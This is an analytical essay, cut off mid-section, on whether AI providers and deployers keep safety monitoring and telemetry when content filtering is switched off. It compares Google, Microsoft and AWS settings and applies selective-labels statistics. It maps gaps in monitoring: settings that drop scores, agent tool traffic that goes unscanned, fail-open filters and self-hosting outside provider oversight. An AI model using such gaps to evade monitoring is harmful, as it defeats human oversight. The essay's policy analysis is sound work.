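# Keeping Safety Monitoring On When Deployers Turn Content Filtering Off

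## What content filtering does and what it leaves behind

A content filter is one or more classifiers that score the text going into and out of an AI model for harm and can block it. Providers, the companies that run large language models and offer them to others (such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon), usually supply filters with the model. Deployers, the organisations that build products or internal tools on those models, can often loosen the filters, and some can stop the blocking altogether. Filtering also produces scores, running counts and sometimes saved copies of the text. Someone could later use this information, known as safety telemetry, to learn that a product was hurting people or that an account was misusing the model. Whether the telemetry stops when the blocking does depends on how the provider has built the system.

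### One request in five steps

In *Azure OpenAI*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Müller (2025) described a tool that turns psychologists' and psychiatrists' dictation into clinical notes. The tool ran on Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI's models, whose filter kept blocking phrases that a psychiatric record has to contain, such as "suicidal thoughts considered / denied". Müller had already lowered the settings as far as the service allowed and had asked for an exemption, with no visible result. Suppose a psychiatrist at a hospital that uses such a tool dictates "patient reports past suicidal ideation".

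The filter first scores the psychiatrist's sentence. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* says the filter runs both the prompt and the response through models that look for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and grades each as safe, low, medium or high. Microsoft grades self-harm terms in a medical context as safe, personal experiences of self-harm that include seeking professional help as low, and personal experiences of suicide as medium. The sentence fits all three descriptions, so its correct grade is unclear. If the classifier flags it, meaning marks it as possibly harmful, the flag may be wrong.

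The system then reports the score to the deployer's software. A sample response in Google's *Safety and content filters* gives "dangerous content" a probability of 0.95 (how likely the text is to be harmful) and a severity of 0.43 (how bad the harm would be). Three other categories have probabilities below 0.23. Some platforms let the deployer stop at this point by choosing a detect-only mode. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* defines a "Detect" action that returns what the classifier found and does nothing else.

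A reported score is lost unless someone stores it. Microsoft does not keep prompts or responses for filtering, so a hospital that wants a history of its flags has to save them itself. Microsoft may keep some text for its own abuse monitoring, however. When it finds signs of abuse in a customer's traffic, it may select a sample of prompts and responses for review, and it has a separate data store for the text that employees read. It matters a great deal to the patient how much a record contains, which can range from a daily count to the psychiatrist's full note.

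A person or a machine then reviews the flagged material and decides whether the flag was right. A clinician at the hospital would dismiss this one immediately. Microsoft, as a provider, has a language model do the first review by default and brings in an employee when the automated review's confidence is too low.

Enforcement is any action a person or system takes because of a score or finding. Blocking happens within the request, right after scoring and before anyone has reviewed anything, so the hospital's software gets an error message instead of a note. Suspension is slower. Microsoft emails the customer, usually allows a chance to explain or fix the problem, and may then cut off access.

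Most combinations of the five steps are possible for the same sentence:

| What happens to the psychiatrist's sentence | Scored | Reported | Stored | Reviewed | Enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The filter blocks it and nobody keeps a record | yes | yes, as an error | no | no | yes |
| Detect-only mode; the tool ignores the score | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Detect-only mode; the hospital saves the flags and a clinician reads them | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
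| The hospital archives every transcript and runs no classifier | no | no | yes | no | no |
| The provider's automated reviewer reads it in passing and keeps nothing | yes | no | no | yes | no |

The steps are not fully independent, because a filter cannot report or act on a score it never computed. If Microsoft's filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered even though nobody chose that, and the response includes an error note. A deployer whose software does not check for that note will mistake a missing score for a clean one.

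The deployer and the provider split control over these steps, and the psychiatrist and the patient have none. The deployer picks the thresholds, whether a flag blocks content or is only informational, and what to save on its own systems. The provider decides which of those choices exist and who gets them. Microsoft, for example, lets only approved customers turn its filters off. The provider also runs its own monitoring and can suspend access.

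### Three things people call "the filter"

Müller asked for an exemption from "the Self-Harm axis", a setting of the configurable filter. If Microsoft had granted it, two other mechanisms would have stayed in place.

Turning content filtering off does not remove the model's own tendency to refuse, which comes from its training. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court runs models on its own machines to translate and summarise criminal rulings, many of which describe sexual violence. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) tested five models of the kind the court uses on 5,200 prompts built from 100 passages in public rulings. GPT-OSS 20B refused 14.7% of the summaries and Llama 3.3 70B refused 7.2%. Gemma 4 refused almost nothing but attached warnings to 26.5% of its translations, and Qwen3 neither refused nor attached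 warnings. Changing filter settings would not change these figures, because the behaviour is in the model.

Explaining the context to the model may or may not reduce refusals. In a smaller trial by Wuhrmann and colleagues, a one-sentence instruction identifying the user as a court halved Llama's refusals. But *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that giving four small models a legal role multiplied their refusals by 2 to 20.

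The configurable filter is software separate from the model. Google states that its filters "don't directly influence the model's behavior", and the model gets no feedback when a filter blocks a response. According to Google's *Safety settings*, the adjustable filters are off by default for developers because Google considers the model safe enough without them. Some blocks, such as Google's block on child sexual abuse material, are not adjustable.

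The third is abuse monitoring, in which the provider looks for misuse across a customer's traffic. Microsoft's version considers how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, and whether the pattern looks deliberate, as with repeated attempts to get the model to break its rules. Google and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describe similar systems, which can likewise lead to suspension. A psychiatric service will regularly trigger self-harm flags, so the provider's automated system could still treat a hospital as a problem customer even after the hospital got the block lifted.

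Confusing a filter's block with a model's refusal makes the data misleading. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026), an audit of whether models keep to the safety policies they state, sent the prompt "How do I hunt down a human?" to OpenAI's o4-mini through Microsoft's cloud. The filter stopped the prompt before the model produced anything, and the audit recorded a refusal, with a note that the provider's filter was the cause. Without the note, a reader would think the model had refused. A deployer can also miss the filtering entirely. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that when the company's classifiers cut off an answer, the result arrives as a successful response, so a deployer that watches only its error rate will not notice.

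### Why deployers switch blocking off

Some work consists of handling harmful text. A content moderation system has to read abuse to classify it, and Google's *Gemini for safety filtering and content moderation* advises deployers to turn off Gemini's safety filters for that job because they interfere with it.

Content filters wrongly flag some ordinary medical records. *Identifying incarceration status in the electronic health record using large language models* ran 200 emergency department notes through GPT-4 on Microsoft's cloud, and the content filter left three without a usable answer, so the researchers had to exclude them. That is only 1.5% of the notes, but a filter that screens for violence and self-harm does not exclude notes at random. A Microsoft forum moderator who answered Müller conceded that the system cannot distinguish a clinical assessment from a real expression of intent,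 and suggested that a clinician approve or redact each transcript before it reaches the model. Redaction would be little use to Müller, who had complained that the phrases are mandatory.

Courts and law firms handle the same kind of material as the Swiss judges. Novelists and historians can have their writing blocked because of how the severity scale is defined. Microsoft rates a fictional character who plans suicide as low-level self-harm content, a slur quoted in a research paper as low-level hate, and a reference to the Holocaust without any endorsement as medium-level violence. A deployer that blocks everything rated "low" or above would block all three, even with the classifier working as Microsoft describes. Security testers need a model that will discuss attacks. Google offers them a "Cyber Permissive" version of its Gemini 4 Argon model, and reserves the right to log its prompts and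 responses for up to 30 days.

Nearly all of these are reasons not to interrupt the work, and they have little bearing on whether anyone should keep a record of it. Confidentiality, however, is a reason not to keep one. Microsoft accepts that some customers do not want, or have no right, to let it store and read their prompts. Zero data retention, under which a provider keeps no text after processing, is one arrangement for such customers. A hospital may therefore have one reason to lift the block and a different reason to refuse the record, and it is easy to mistake the first for a reason to do both.

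### A precedent in computer security

Operating systems have long let administrators choose between blocking a violation and only logging it. SELinux, a security component of Linux, checks what each program tries to do against a policy. In enforcing mode, it blocks whatever the policy forbids. *Changing SELinux states and modes*, from Red Hat, which sells a widely used version of Linux, describes two ways to relax this. In permissive mode, SELinux logs violations but allows them. When SELinux is disabled, the system loads no policy and logs no violations. Red Hat tells administrators who must debug a live system to use permissive mode temporarily instead of disabling SELinux.

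The choice need not apply to the whole machine. Red Hat's *SELinux States and Modes* describes an example in which an administrator makes the web server permissive while the rest of the system stays in enforcing mode. The hospital could similarly lift the self-harm block for the transcription tool and leave every other block in place.

Some quirks of permissive logs also apply to monitoring with content filtering off. In permissive mode, SELinux logs only the first of a series of identical violations, so the log shows that a violation happened but not how often. A program in permissive mode also keeps running past the point where enforcement would have stopped it, and can then cause further violations that would not have occurred under enforcement. Similarly, an unblocked conversation continues after its first flag and can trigger more flags.

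The comparison with SELinux applies to the engineering but to little else. An SELinux log lists programs and files and normally stays with the machine's owner, whereas a log of psychiatric notes contains what patients said, and a company they have never heard of may hold it. Some AI products also don't separate filtering from monitoring. Microsoft requires customers of its healthcare agent service to turn on the filters for hate, sexual content, self-harm, violence and attempts to bypass the model's rules, because the service uses those filters for abuse monitoring.

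### The question and the argument

When a deployer switches blocking off, should the record of harm survive, and if so, who should hold it, read it and act on it? The argument for keeping the record has five premises:

1. Providers can separate blocking from monitoring, so that ending one does not end the other.
2. Unfiltered use is informative: it shows harms that blocking would have hidden or cut short.
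3. If the record goes, voluntary reports from users and deployers will not fill the gap.
4. Active monitoring, which means searching the records of a defined set of deployments without waiting for a complaint, can fill it.
5. Providers and deployers can keep the costs of that monitoring acceptable, including the cost to privacy.

If all five premises hold, a deployer's decision to stop blocking is not by itself a good reason to stop monitoring. SELinux supports only the first, and only by showing what engineers can build. The third and fourth concern how people report harm and how investigators find it, and drug and device regulators have decades of experience with both.

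The second premise is weaker than it looks, as the hospital example shows. The hospital would learn a lot about the classifier from a thousand flags on "suicidal thoughts denied", but almost nothing about its patients. The dangerous transcription error is dropping the word "denied", and a classifier that scores text for harmful content cannot detect that.

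## Which settings stop blocking and which also end the record

The first premise was that monitoring can continue after blocking ends. Both the deployer and the provider may be monitoring. The deployer sees the scores that the provider returns with each response and can save them. The provider also runs its own abuse monitoring across its customers' traffic. A setting that removes the deployer's scores may not affect the provider's monitoring.

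### Google's two ways to stop blocking

Google's cloud platform gives deployers two settings that stop the configurable filter from blocking, BLOCK_NONE and OFF. Under BLOCK_NONE, Google still scores responses and returns the scores so the deployer can apply its own rules, but under OFF it returns no scores.

The difference is easy to see in one of Google's code samples, which instructs Gemini to be as mean as possible and asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark. In the result that Google prints, the filter gives the reply a harassment probability of 0.72 and a severity of 0.31. It then blocks the reply, because the sample uses the strictest threshold. A deployer that had stopped the blocking would have received this instead:

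| Part of the response | With BLOCK_NONE | With OFF |
|---|---|---|
| The insults | yes | yes |
| Harassment | probability 0.72, severity 0.31 | nothing |
| Hate speech | probability 0.00003 | nothing |
| Dangerous content | probability 0.000004 | nothing |
| Sexually explicit content | probability 0.00002 | nothing |

Nothing in the right-hand column would distinguish the insults from harmless text. Missing scores also don't prove that the filter is off. In *Safety Filters not working for gemini-2.5-flash-image*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reported setting all four filters to their strictest level and still getting explicit content, with an empty field where the scores should have been.

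Google restricts BLOCK_NONE, the setting that keeps the scores. According to an error message quoted in another forum post, *Issue with LLM-specific metrics in Google Cloud Vertex AI Evaluation Framework*, customers can get access by asking a Google account team to add them to a list of approved customers or by switching to monthly invoiced billing. OFF needs no permission and has been the default since Gemini 2.5 Flash. A deployer that never changes its safety settings therefore has no scores, while one that wants scores without blocking has to qualify for BLOCK_NONE. This seems backwards, and Google does not explain it. The restriction may date from when the filters blocked by default, since one code template on Google's page still labels medium blocking as the default.

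A deployer without access to BLOCK_NONE can get nearly the same result by blocking only content that the filter rates "high". The filter also returns scores for responses it lets through, so the deployer would lose the worst responses and keep a record of the rest.

According to Google's *Safety (Responsible AI)*, the configurable filter covers only responses, so it would score the hospital's finished note but not the psychiatrist's dictation. It also has no category for self-harm. But Google does not change the filter for a model it has already released, so a deployer that keeps the same model can compare scores from month to month.

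For its separate developer service, Google lists only "off" and three levels of blocking, with no equivalent of BLOCK_NONE. When a filter blocks something, the developer gets an error with a one-word reason, such as "safety", but none of the blocked text.

Google's cloud customers can also buy scoring as an extra. Google's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes Model Armor, a service that screens prompts before they reach Gemini and responses before they reach the deployer's software. Its inspect-only mode is the default when an administrator turns the service on for a whole project from the command line. The project-wide setting covers requests from developers who never thought about safety settings, although a developer can override it for a single request.

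Model Armor leaves gaps too. The integration does not screen PDFs or other uploaded files, and if the service is unreachable, Gemini answers without screening. The deployer also has to turn on logging to see any results, and according to Google's *Configure logging*, the log contains the prompt and response as well as the findings. A hospital that wanted only the scores would therefore also store a second copy of its psychiatric notes. With BLOCK_NONE, it could save the scores and discard the text.

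### Microsoft's "annotate only" and "no filters"

Microsoft's *Configure content filters* lists "Annotate only", which returns scores without blocking, and "No filters". Both require Microsoft's approval. Only "managed customers" can apply, and Microsoft says it is not currently possible to become one, so a hospital that signed up today could get neither setting. Because the approval requirement applies to both, it at least gives deployers no reason to prefer "No filters", which provides less information.

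Any Microsoft customer can choose to block only high-severity content and still receive scores for the rest. By Microsoft's definitions, most of what a psychiatrist dictates should fall below "high" and pass through. But Müller had loosened the settings as far as the service allowed and the filter still blocked the phrases, so the classifier presumably rated them higher than the definitions suggest.

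The effect of "No filters" on the scores is less clear. The description says only that the filter lets everything through, whatever severity it detects, which could mean that detection continues. For the newer version of the product, Microsoft says explicitly that setting a type of harm to "Off" disables detection for it, so there is no score to return.

Deployers have fewer options for agents, which are AI systems that use other software to carry out a task. Microsoft offers "annotate and block" for agents but not "annotate" alone. A deployer whose agent has to read violent material without interruption must get Microsoft's approval to turn detection off, and then loses the scores. An agent's settings also replace those of the model underneath it. In Microsoft's example, violence detection is on for both the model and the agent, but the agent's settings cover only the user's messages and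 the final answer, so nothing scans what the agent sends to other software or what comes back.

Microsoft also provides a Risks & Safety dashboard for deployments that use a content filter configuration. One chart counts everything the filter flagged by severity, including content it did not block, so it should still work in annotate-only mode. Another view lists potentially abusive users, whom Microsoft describes as users whose behaviour led to blocked content. Microsoft does not explain what the list shows when nothing is blocked. To get the list, the deployer has to send a user identifier with each request and connect its own database.

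Of the products here, Microsoft ties monitoring to the filters only in the healthcare agent service. The service blocks problematic prompts and records them in a log the customer can read. If someone sends several in a short time, the service blocks that person, or only the conversation if the person has not signed in. The customer can lift the block. Microsoft calls this abuse monitoring, and the service's filters have to stay on because of it.

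This is at most a weak counterexample to the first premise. Counting problematic prompts requires knowing which ones the classifier flagged, and annotate-only mode would provide that information, but Microsoft has chosen to sell counting and blocking together.

### Amazon's detect-only tools

On Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, a deployer sets up its own filter, which AWS calls a guardrail. AWS presents detect mode as a way to test a guardrail before turning blocking on. In AWS's sample report from this mode, the guardrail detected violence with low confidence and took no action. AWS sets no limit on how long the test can last.

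In June 2026 AWS released a tool that scores text but cannot block it. According to AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*, a deployer's software can send the API any piece of text and get back a score from 0 to 1 for each check, and the deployer doesn't have to set up a guardrail first. The software can check a prompt before it reaches the model, a response afterwards, or the text an agent exchanges with other software. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) explains that AWS offers this because an agent may take dozens of steps for one request, and the risks differ from step to step.

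AWS customers can also get a record of a guardrail being removed. According to AWS, its threat detection service GuardDuty can flag suspicious activity, such as a user logging in from a new location and removing a guardrail. The alert would not show what happened afterwards, but it would give an investigator a date to start from.

### What the provider still sees

Everything so far concerns what the deployer can see. A response without scores means that the deployer can no longer see the harm, but it doesn't show whether the provider still can.

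Microsoft comes closest to describing two separate systems. It runs abuse monitoring in addition to the content filter, and lists content classification as one step in that monitoring. Customers apply separately to change the filter and to change the monitoring. Even for customers approved for reduced monitoring, Microsoft may still have an AI model review prompts and responses as they pass through. Because the monitoring has its own approval process, turning off the filter probably doesn't end it, but Microsoft does not state that classification continues when a customer chooses "No filters".

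Google is less clear. It uses "automated safety classifiers" to look for abuse but does not say whether the OFF setting affects them. One version of its abuse monitoring page links to the page on configurable filters for an explanation of how those classifiers work, while another version has no such link. The link suggests that the two systems may share technology, but even if they do, a customer's setting might apply to only one of them.

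Google says it scans its developer service for hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content, which are also categories in the filter that developers can turn off. Employees may review material flagged by "safety filters and abuse detection systems". If reviewers rely partly on the filter, they would lose some flags when a developer turned it off, though the other scanning would continue.

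AWS writes only that Bedrock "may use" automated abuse detection, and does not mention guardrails in that connection.

The evidence is much better for some of the newest models, because the provider logs all prompts and responses. Google does this for models it designates "Advanced AI", including Anthropic's Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT Astra, and runs classifiers on the logs. AWS does the same for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. Logging all traffic includes traffic from deployers that have turned filtering off, although some customers have zero data retention. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged. This implies that a classifier checks the traffic whether or not the deployer has its own guardrail, but AWS does not confirm this.

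For other models, the first premise is well supported on the deployer's side but only plausible on the provider's side. Each company could settle the question by adding one sentence to its documentation.

### When there is no provider

The Swiss Federal Supreme Court runs its models on its own machines, so the companies that made the models receive no prompts or scores to monitor. If the court runs no classifier, there is no safety telemetry unless it saves the text.

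The court could build its own record. Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety* advertises a version of the company's classifier that customers can run on their own premises or devices. AWS lets deployers use its guardrails with models that run elsewhere, but the court would have to send AWS the text and would lose much of the confidentiality of running the model in-house.

Nova Forge lets customers build their own versions of Amazon's Nova models. AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* explains that AWS still classifies content automatically when a customer runs one of these models on SageMaker, Amazon's hosting service. AWS staff do not see the text.

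In the table, "Not stated" means the company describes its own abuse monitoring but does not say whether the setting affects it.

| Setting | Blocks content? | Deployer gets scores? | Provider's own monitoring still classifies? | Approval needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, BLOCK_NONE | no | yes | not stated | yes |
| Google, OFF | no | no | not stated | no, it is the default |
| Google, Model Armor in inspect-only mode | no | findings, if logging is on | not stated | none mentioned |
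| Microsoft, "Annotate only" | no | yes | not stated | yes |
| Microsoft, "Off" | no | no | not stated | yes |
| Microsoft, healthcare agent service | yes | a log of problematic prompts | yes, using the required filters | the filters must stay on |
| AWS, guardrail in detect mode | no | yes | not stated | none mentioned |
| AWS, detect-only interface | no | yes | not stated | none mentioned |
| Model on the deployer's own machines | only if the deployer adds a filter | only if the deployer adds a classifier | no | no |

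All three companies have built a way to score content without blocking it, so whether a deployer ends up with a record depends mostly on defaults and permissions, not engineering. Rules that apply only to providers would not cover the setup in the last row, so a deployer could avoid monitoring by switching to it.

### Delay, cost and unread logs

Engineers have three practical objections to leaving the classifiers on. One is delay. Microsoft estimates that its guardrails add about 50 to 100 milliseconds at each point where they check content. The hospital's tool would need two checks, one on the dictation and one on the note, adding 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, which a psychiatrist would hardly notice. An agent that calls other software 20 times, with a check before and after each call, would need 42 checks including those on the user's request and the final answer. If the checks ran one after another,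 they would add 2.1 to 4.2 seconds.

A filter cannot avoid that delay because it has to check the text before it goes out, but monitoring can happen afterwards. A deployer using AWS's detect-only interface can send the response first and score it later, and AWS runs its own abuse detection for some models offline, on stored traffic. Avoiding delay is therefore a good reason to turn off blocking, but not to stop keeping a record.

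Cost is harder to assess. Google lists cost and delay as drawbacks of Model Armor, and of using a second Gemini model as a filter, but gives no figures. A deployer that switches from blocking to detect-only mode still runs the same classifier, so scoring should cost about the same. Storing the scores is cheap. The full set in Google's sample response takes up less than a kilobyte, so a product that handles a million responses a day would add less than a gigabyte of scores daily. Saving the text would take more space, and paying people to read it would probably cost far more than storing the scores or the text.

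The third and most serious objection is that nobody will read the logs. Model Armor's findings stay invisible until someone turns on logging, and Microsoft's list of abusive users stays empty until someone connects a database. Google's security dashboard displays Model Armor's findings, but only for certain kinds of agents. A hospital that set all this up would then receive self-harm flags on its psychiatrists' work every day, nearly all of them for ordinary notes. A clinician who has dismissed several hundred of these flags will probably not look closely at the next one.

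Deployers can reduce the number of uninformative flags because Google and Microsoft both report a separate score for each type of harm. A hospital on Microsoft's service could discard the self-harm scores from the transcription tool, where they mean very little, and keep the hate speech scores, since psychiatrists seldom dictate hate speech. Staff would have far fewer flags to read, and each would be more likely to need review.

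## How much unfiltered deployments can teach about harm

The second premise was that unfiltered use shows harms that blocking would have hidden or cut short. Checking whether a flag was right means finding out what the text said and what the user did with it, and blocking removes some of that evidence.

### What a block hides

Suppose someone asks a general-purpose chatbot how many tablets of a common painkiller are dangerous. If the filter blocks the prompt, the model never writes an answer, and the record contains only the question. If the filter blocks the response instead, a reviewer with permission to read it can judge whether it was dangerous, but the conversation still ends there. The next message might have been "my two-year-old just swallowed four", or might have revealed that the person was planning an overdose. Statisticians call this censoring. The observation stops before anyone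 learns the outcome, as it does when a patient leaves a drug trial early.

Even an unblocked conversation rarely shows whether anyone got hurt. Fraud teams eventually get this kind of information. Manapat explains in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* that at Stripe, which processes online payments, a cardholder may take a week or two months to dispute a fraudulent charge, but Stripe eventually learns from the dispute that the charge was bad. AI providers have no equivalent to these disputes. A reviewer can judge whether a chatbot's answer was dangerous, but not whether the user acted on it. Telemetry can usually count only harmful outputs, meaning text that a competent reviewer would call dangerous.

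A count of flags is a poor measure of harm, because the provider decides how readily the classifier flags. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to flag some requests that are likely benign, so that fewer dangerous ones get past. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the system sent flagged requests to a less capable model. In *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026) typed 500 health questions into Fable 5 the week of its release, and the system rerouted 243 of them, including "Can you survive ovarian cancer?" That question seems harmless, though nobody independently checked that the questions were. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 218 of the 243 and declined 70 questions that the Fable 5 system had not rerouted.

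Two months later, Anthropic retrained its biology classifier and reduced biology-related rerouting by about 85% in its tests, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anyone using flags to measure danger would have seen a sharp drop in apparent danger in August, even if users had kept asking the same questions.

### The selective labels problem

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes a general version of the difficulty. When a judge makes a bail decision, the court finds out whether the defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them. The released defendants are not a random sample, so a model that predicts well for them may predict badly for everyone else.

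The gap is worse in one direction than the other. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that wanted to automate small loans. Repayment records showed whether the model would have been right to reject applicants whom a loan officer had approved, but there were no such records for applicants whom the model would have approved and the officer had rejected, because they never received loans.

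A deployer that blocks everything rated "medium" or above can see what happened after responses rated "low", so it can estimate what a stricter filter would achieve. It has no such record for the responses that a looser filter would let through. Filtered traffic is therefore least informative about whether to stop blocking.

D'Amour gives a formula for how much remains unknown in a comparison of a live system with an untested one. In its simplest form, the difference between their weighted error rates can lie anywhere in a range of width (1 + ℓ) × P. P is the share of cases that the live system refused and the untested one would have accepted, and ℓ is the weight of a wrong refusal relative to a wrong acceptance. If the looser filter would pass an extra 0.5% of responses and the two mistakes count equally, the range is 2 × 0.5%, or one percentage point. If harmful outputs occur once in 100,000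 responses, that range is a thousand times the rate the deployer is trying to measure. Reading the blocked responses would narrow the range but would not reveal what users would have done next.

Lakkaraju and colleagues found a partial way around the problem, which they call contraction. It relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers have the model pick the 10 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to detain, then compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80 to see which group missed more court dates. The model only removes people from a group that the lenient judge released, so every outcome needed for the comparison is on record. The researchers tested the method on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice.

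*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) applied the same idea to bail decisions in New York City. In its simulations, an algorithm could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime.

An unfiltered deployment resembles the lenient judge because it lets through what others stop, which makes it possible to see what happens next. But contraction works only if the lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Courts often assign cases almost at random, whereas deployers choose their own settings. A content moderation company and a homework app receive very different traffic, so the moderation company's unfiltered record is of little use for predicting what would happen if the homework app stopped blocking.

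It is better to compare one product before and after it stops blocking. The users and the task stay roughly the same, and so does the classifier if the deployer switches to a detect-only mode. But unrecorded factors may still change. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* warns that such factors can influence both the decision and the outcome, and that ignoring them makes evaluations misleading. For example, a hospital might lift the block in the same week that it starts having a clinician check every note. If the harm rate then fell, it would look from the scores alone as though removing the filter had helped.

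Some content is blocked everywhere, even in deployments with filtering turned off. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that the usual statistical corrections require every kind of case to have some chance of appearing in the data, an assumption that is rarely reasonable when decision-makers always refuse the obvious cases. For example, unfiltered deployments will not show what would happen if Google lifted its fixed block on child sexual abuse material, and that gap is worth accepting.

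### An invented example of missing records

Losing the telemetry from unfiltered deployments would matter more if those deployments differed from the rest. The loss is a problem when data are missing not at random, meaning that a record's chance of being missing depends on what it would have contained, even after accounting for all the observed data.

A hypothetical platform has 1,000 deployments that each handle 10,000 requests a day. Fifty of them run with content filtering turned off. Harmful outputs reach users once per 100,000 requests in filtered traffic and once per 1,000 in unfiltered traffic.

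The 950 filtered deployments handle 9.5 million requests a day and produce 95 harmful outputs. The 50 unfiltered ones handle 500,000 requests and produce 500. Together they produce 595, or about 6 per 100,000 requests. If turning off blocking also turns off telemetry, the provider sees only the 95 and estimates a rate of 1 per 100,000. The unmonitored deployments account for 5% of the traffic but 84% of the harmful outputs. Another year of data from the filtered deployments would make the provider's estimate more precise but would not correct it.

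Now suppose the classifier still flags 500 unfiltered outputs a day, but only 2% of them are harmful because most users are moderators or clinicians. The unfiltered deployments then produce 10 harmful outputs, the true total is 105, and the provider's estimate is almost right.

| Per day | All 500 flags are right | 2% of the 500 flags are right |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs in filtered traffic | 95 | 95 |
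| Harmful outputs in unfiltered traffic | 500 | 10 |
| True total | 595 | 105 |
| True rate per 100,000 requests | 5.95 | 1.05 |
| Estimated rate if telemetry ends with blocking | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Total if the provider keeps telemetry and counts every flag as harm | 595 | 595 |

In the last row of the right-hand column, a provider that saved every flag and reviewed none would overstate harm nearly sixfold. That error is much larger than the one it would have made by keeping no record.

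In general, the true rate is 1 + u(k − 1) times the estimate, where u is the unfiltered share of requests and k is the harm rate in unfiltered traffic divided by the rate in filtered traffic. With 5% of traffic unfiltered, the multiplier is 1 + 0.05 × 99, or 5.95, in the left-hand column, where k is 100, and 1.05 in the right-hand column, where k is 2. The true rate is double the estimate when 21% of the flags are right.

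A provider with no telemetry from the 50 deployments cannot tell which column describes its situation. If it assumes nothing about them, their 500,000 responses could all be harmless or all be harmful, so the overall rate could be anything from 0.95 to about 5,000 per 100,000. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact answers only by assuming that the gaps are random given what is on record, and that every kind of case has some chance of appearing. Ending telemetry for every unfiltered deployment violates the second assumption. A reviewer could tell the two columns apart by reading just 100 of the 500 flags, because about 100 of the outputs would be harmful in one case and about two in the other.

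The example makes the classifier look better than it would be, because it assumes that the record contains every harmful output. The 95 harmful outputs in filtered traffic got past the filter, so they have to be detected by some means other than a block. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) shows how much a moderation system can miss. The researchers agreed with 83.7% of the labels that the social network Bluesky had put on a set of 1,000 posts, but when they read 1,000 random posts, they found that Bluesky's system had caught only about 22% of the ones they considered harmful. A classifier with that detection rate would correctly flag about 110 of the 500 harmful outputs in the left-hand column.

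Insurers have a similar problem with fraud. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) argues that an insurer that investigates only suspicious claims can be misled about what fraud looks like, and recommends choosing some claims to investigate partly at random. A provider would likewise need to review some unflagged traffic.

### Who turns filters off

The second premise therefore depends heavily on who the unfiltered deployers are. No provider appears to have published a breakdown of them or said how many of the flags on their traffic are correct. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 consists of individual cases, the rules for getting access, and studies of models that run outside the providers' platforms.

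*Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Imperial College Healthcare, a group of five London hospitals, used GPT-4 on Microsoft's cloud to summarise patients' notes. The default filter blocked some prompts as violent, so the hospitals switched to a custom configuration. In the final test, physicians judged the clinical summary accurate in seven of nine cases. The filter's scores would not have identified the other two, just as they would not identify a dropped "denied". The hospitals belong in the right-hand column of the table.

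Where a provider requires approval to turn filtering off, the approval process also affects which deployers are in the unfiltered group. A moderator on Microsoft's forum told a clinical transcription customer to support its request with a risk assessment, access limits, full audit logging of transcripts and examples of the phrases the filter was blocking. In 2025, Anthropic described manually vetting the users who get models without certain classifiers, including whether they are legitimate organisations and how good their information security is. Such checks should make harmful use rarer, but they apply to the organisation, which may still offer its product to anyone who signs up.

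On Google's cloud service, by contrast, OFF is the default, so the unfiltered group includes every deployer that never thought about the setting. These deployers may be ordinary, but there could be many of them. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 invented deployments were unfiltered and that their harm rate was only 2 per 100,000. The true rate would be 1.9 per 100,000, nearly double the estimate, and the provider would see 10 of the 190 harmful outputs. A provider with that default has a stronger reason to keep its own monitoring running than one that vets every exemption.

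People who seek out models without safeguards are a different group. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 1,643 applications on GitHub that use models whose safety training someone deliberately removed, and classified 25% of them as explicitly malicious. That is too many to dismiss, but it is a share of applications, not of flagged outputs, so it cannot go into the table. It also describes people who chose to avoid a provider's safeguards altogether, and who have little in common with a hospital that needs to dictate "suicidal thoughts denied".

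A provider's telemetry also doesn't cover most of those people. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* describes a scan, run with the internet-mapping company Censys, that found 175,000 publicly accessible computers running AI models outside the platforms' guardrails and monitoring. About 23,000 of them accounted for most of the activity. If use of the big platforms is as uneven, a few large unfiltered deployments could matter more than all the others combined, and the number of deployments would be a poor guide to how much harm the provider cannot see.

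### Whether watching is an experiment on users

Some people will object that recording harm instead of blocking it is a way of experimenting on users. This is a serious objection, because some companies do let harm happen in order to measure it.

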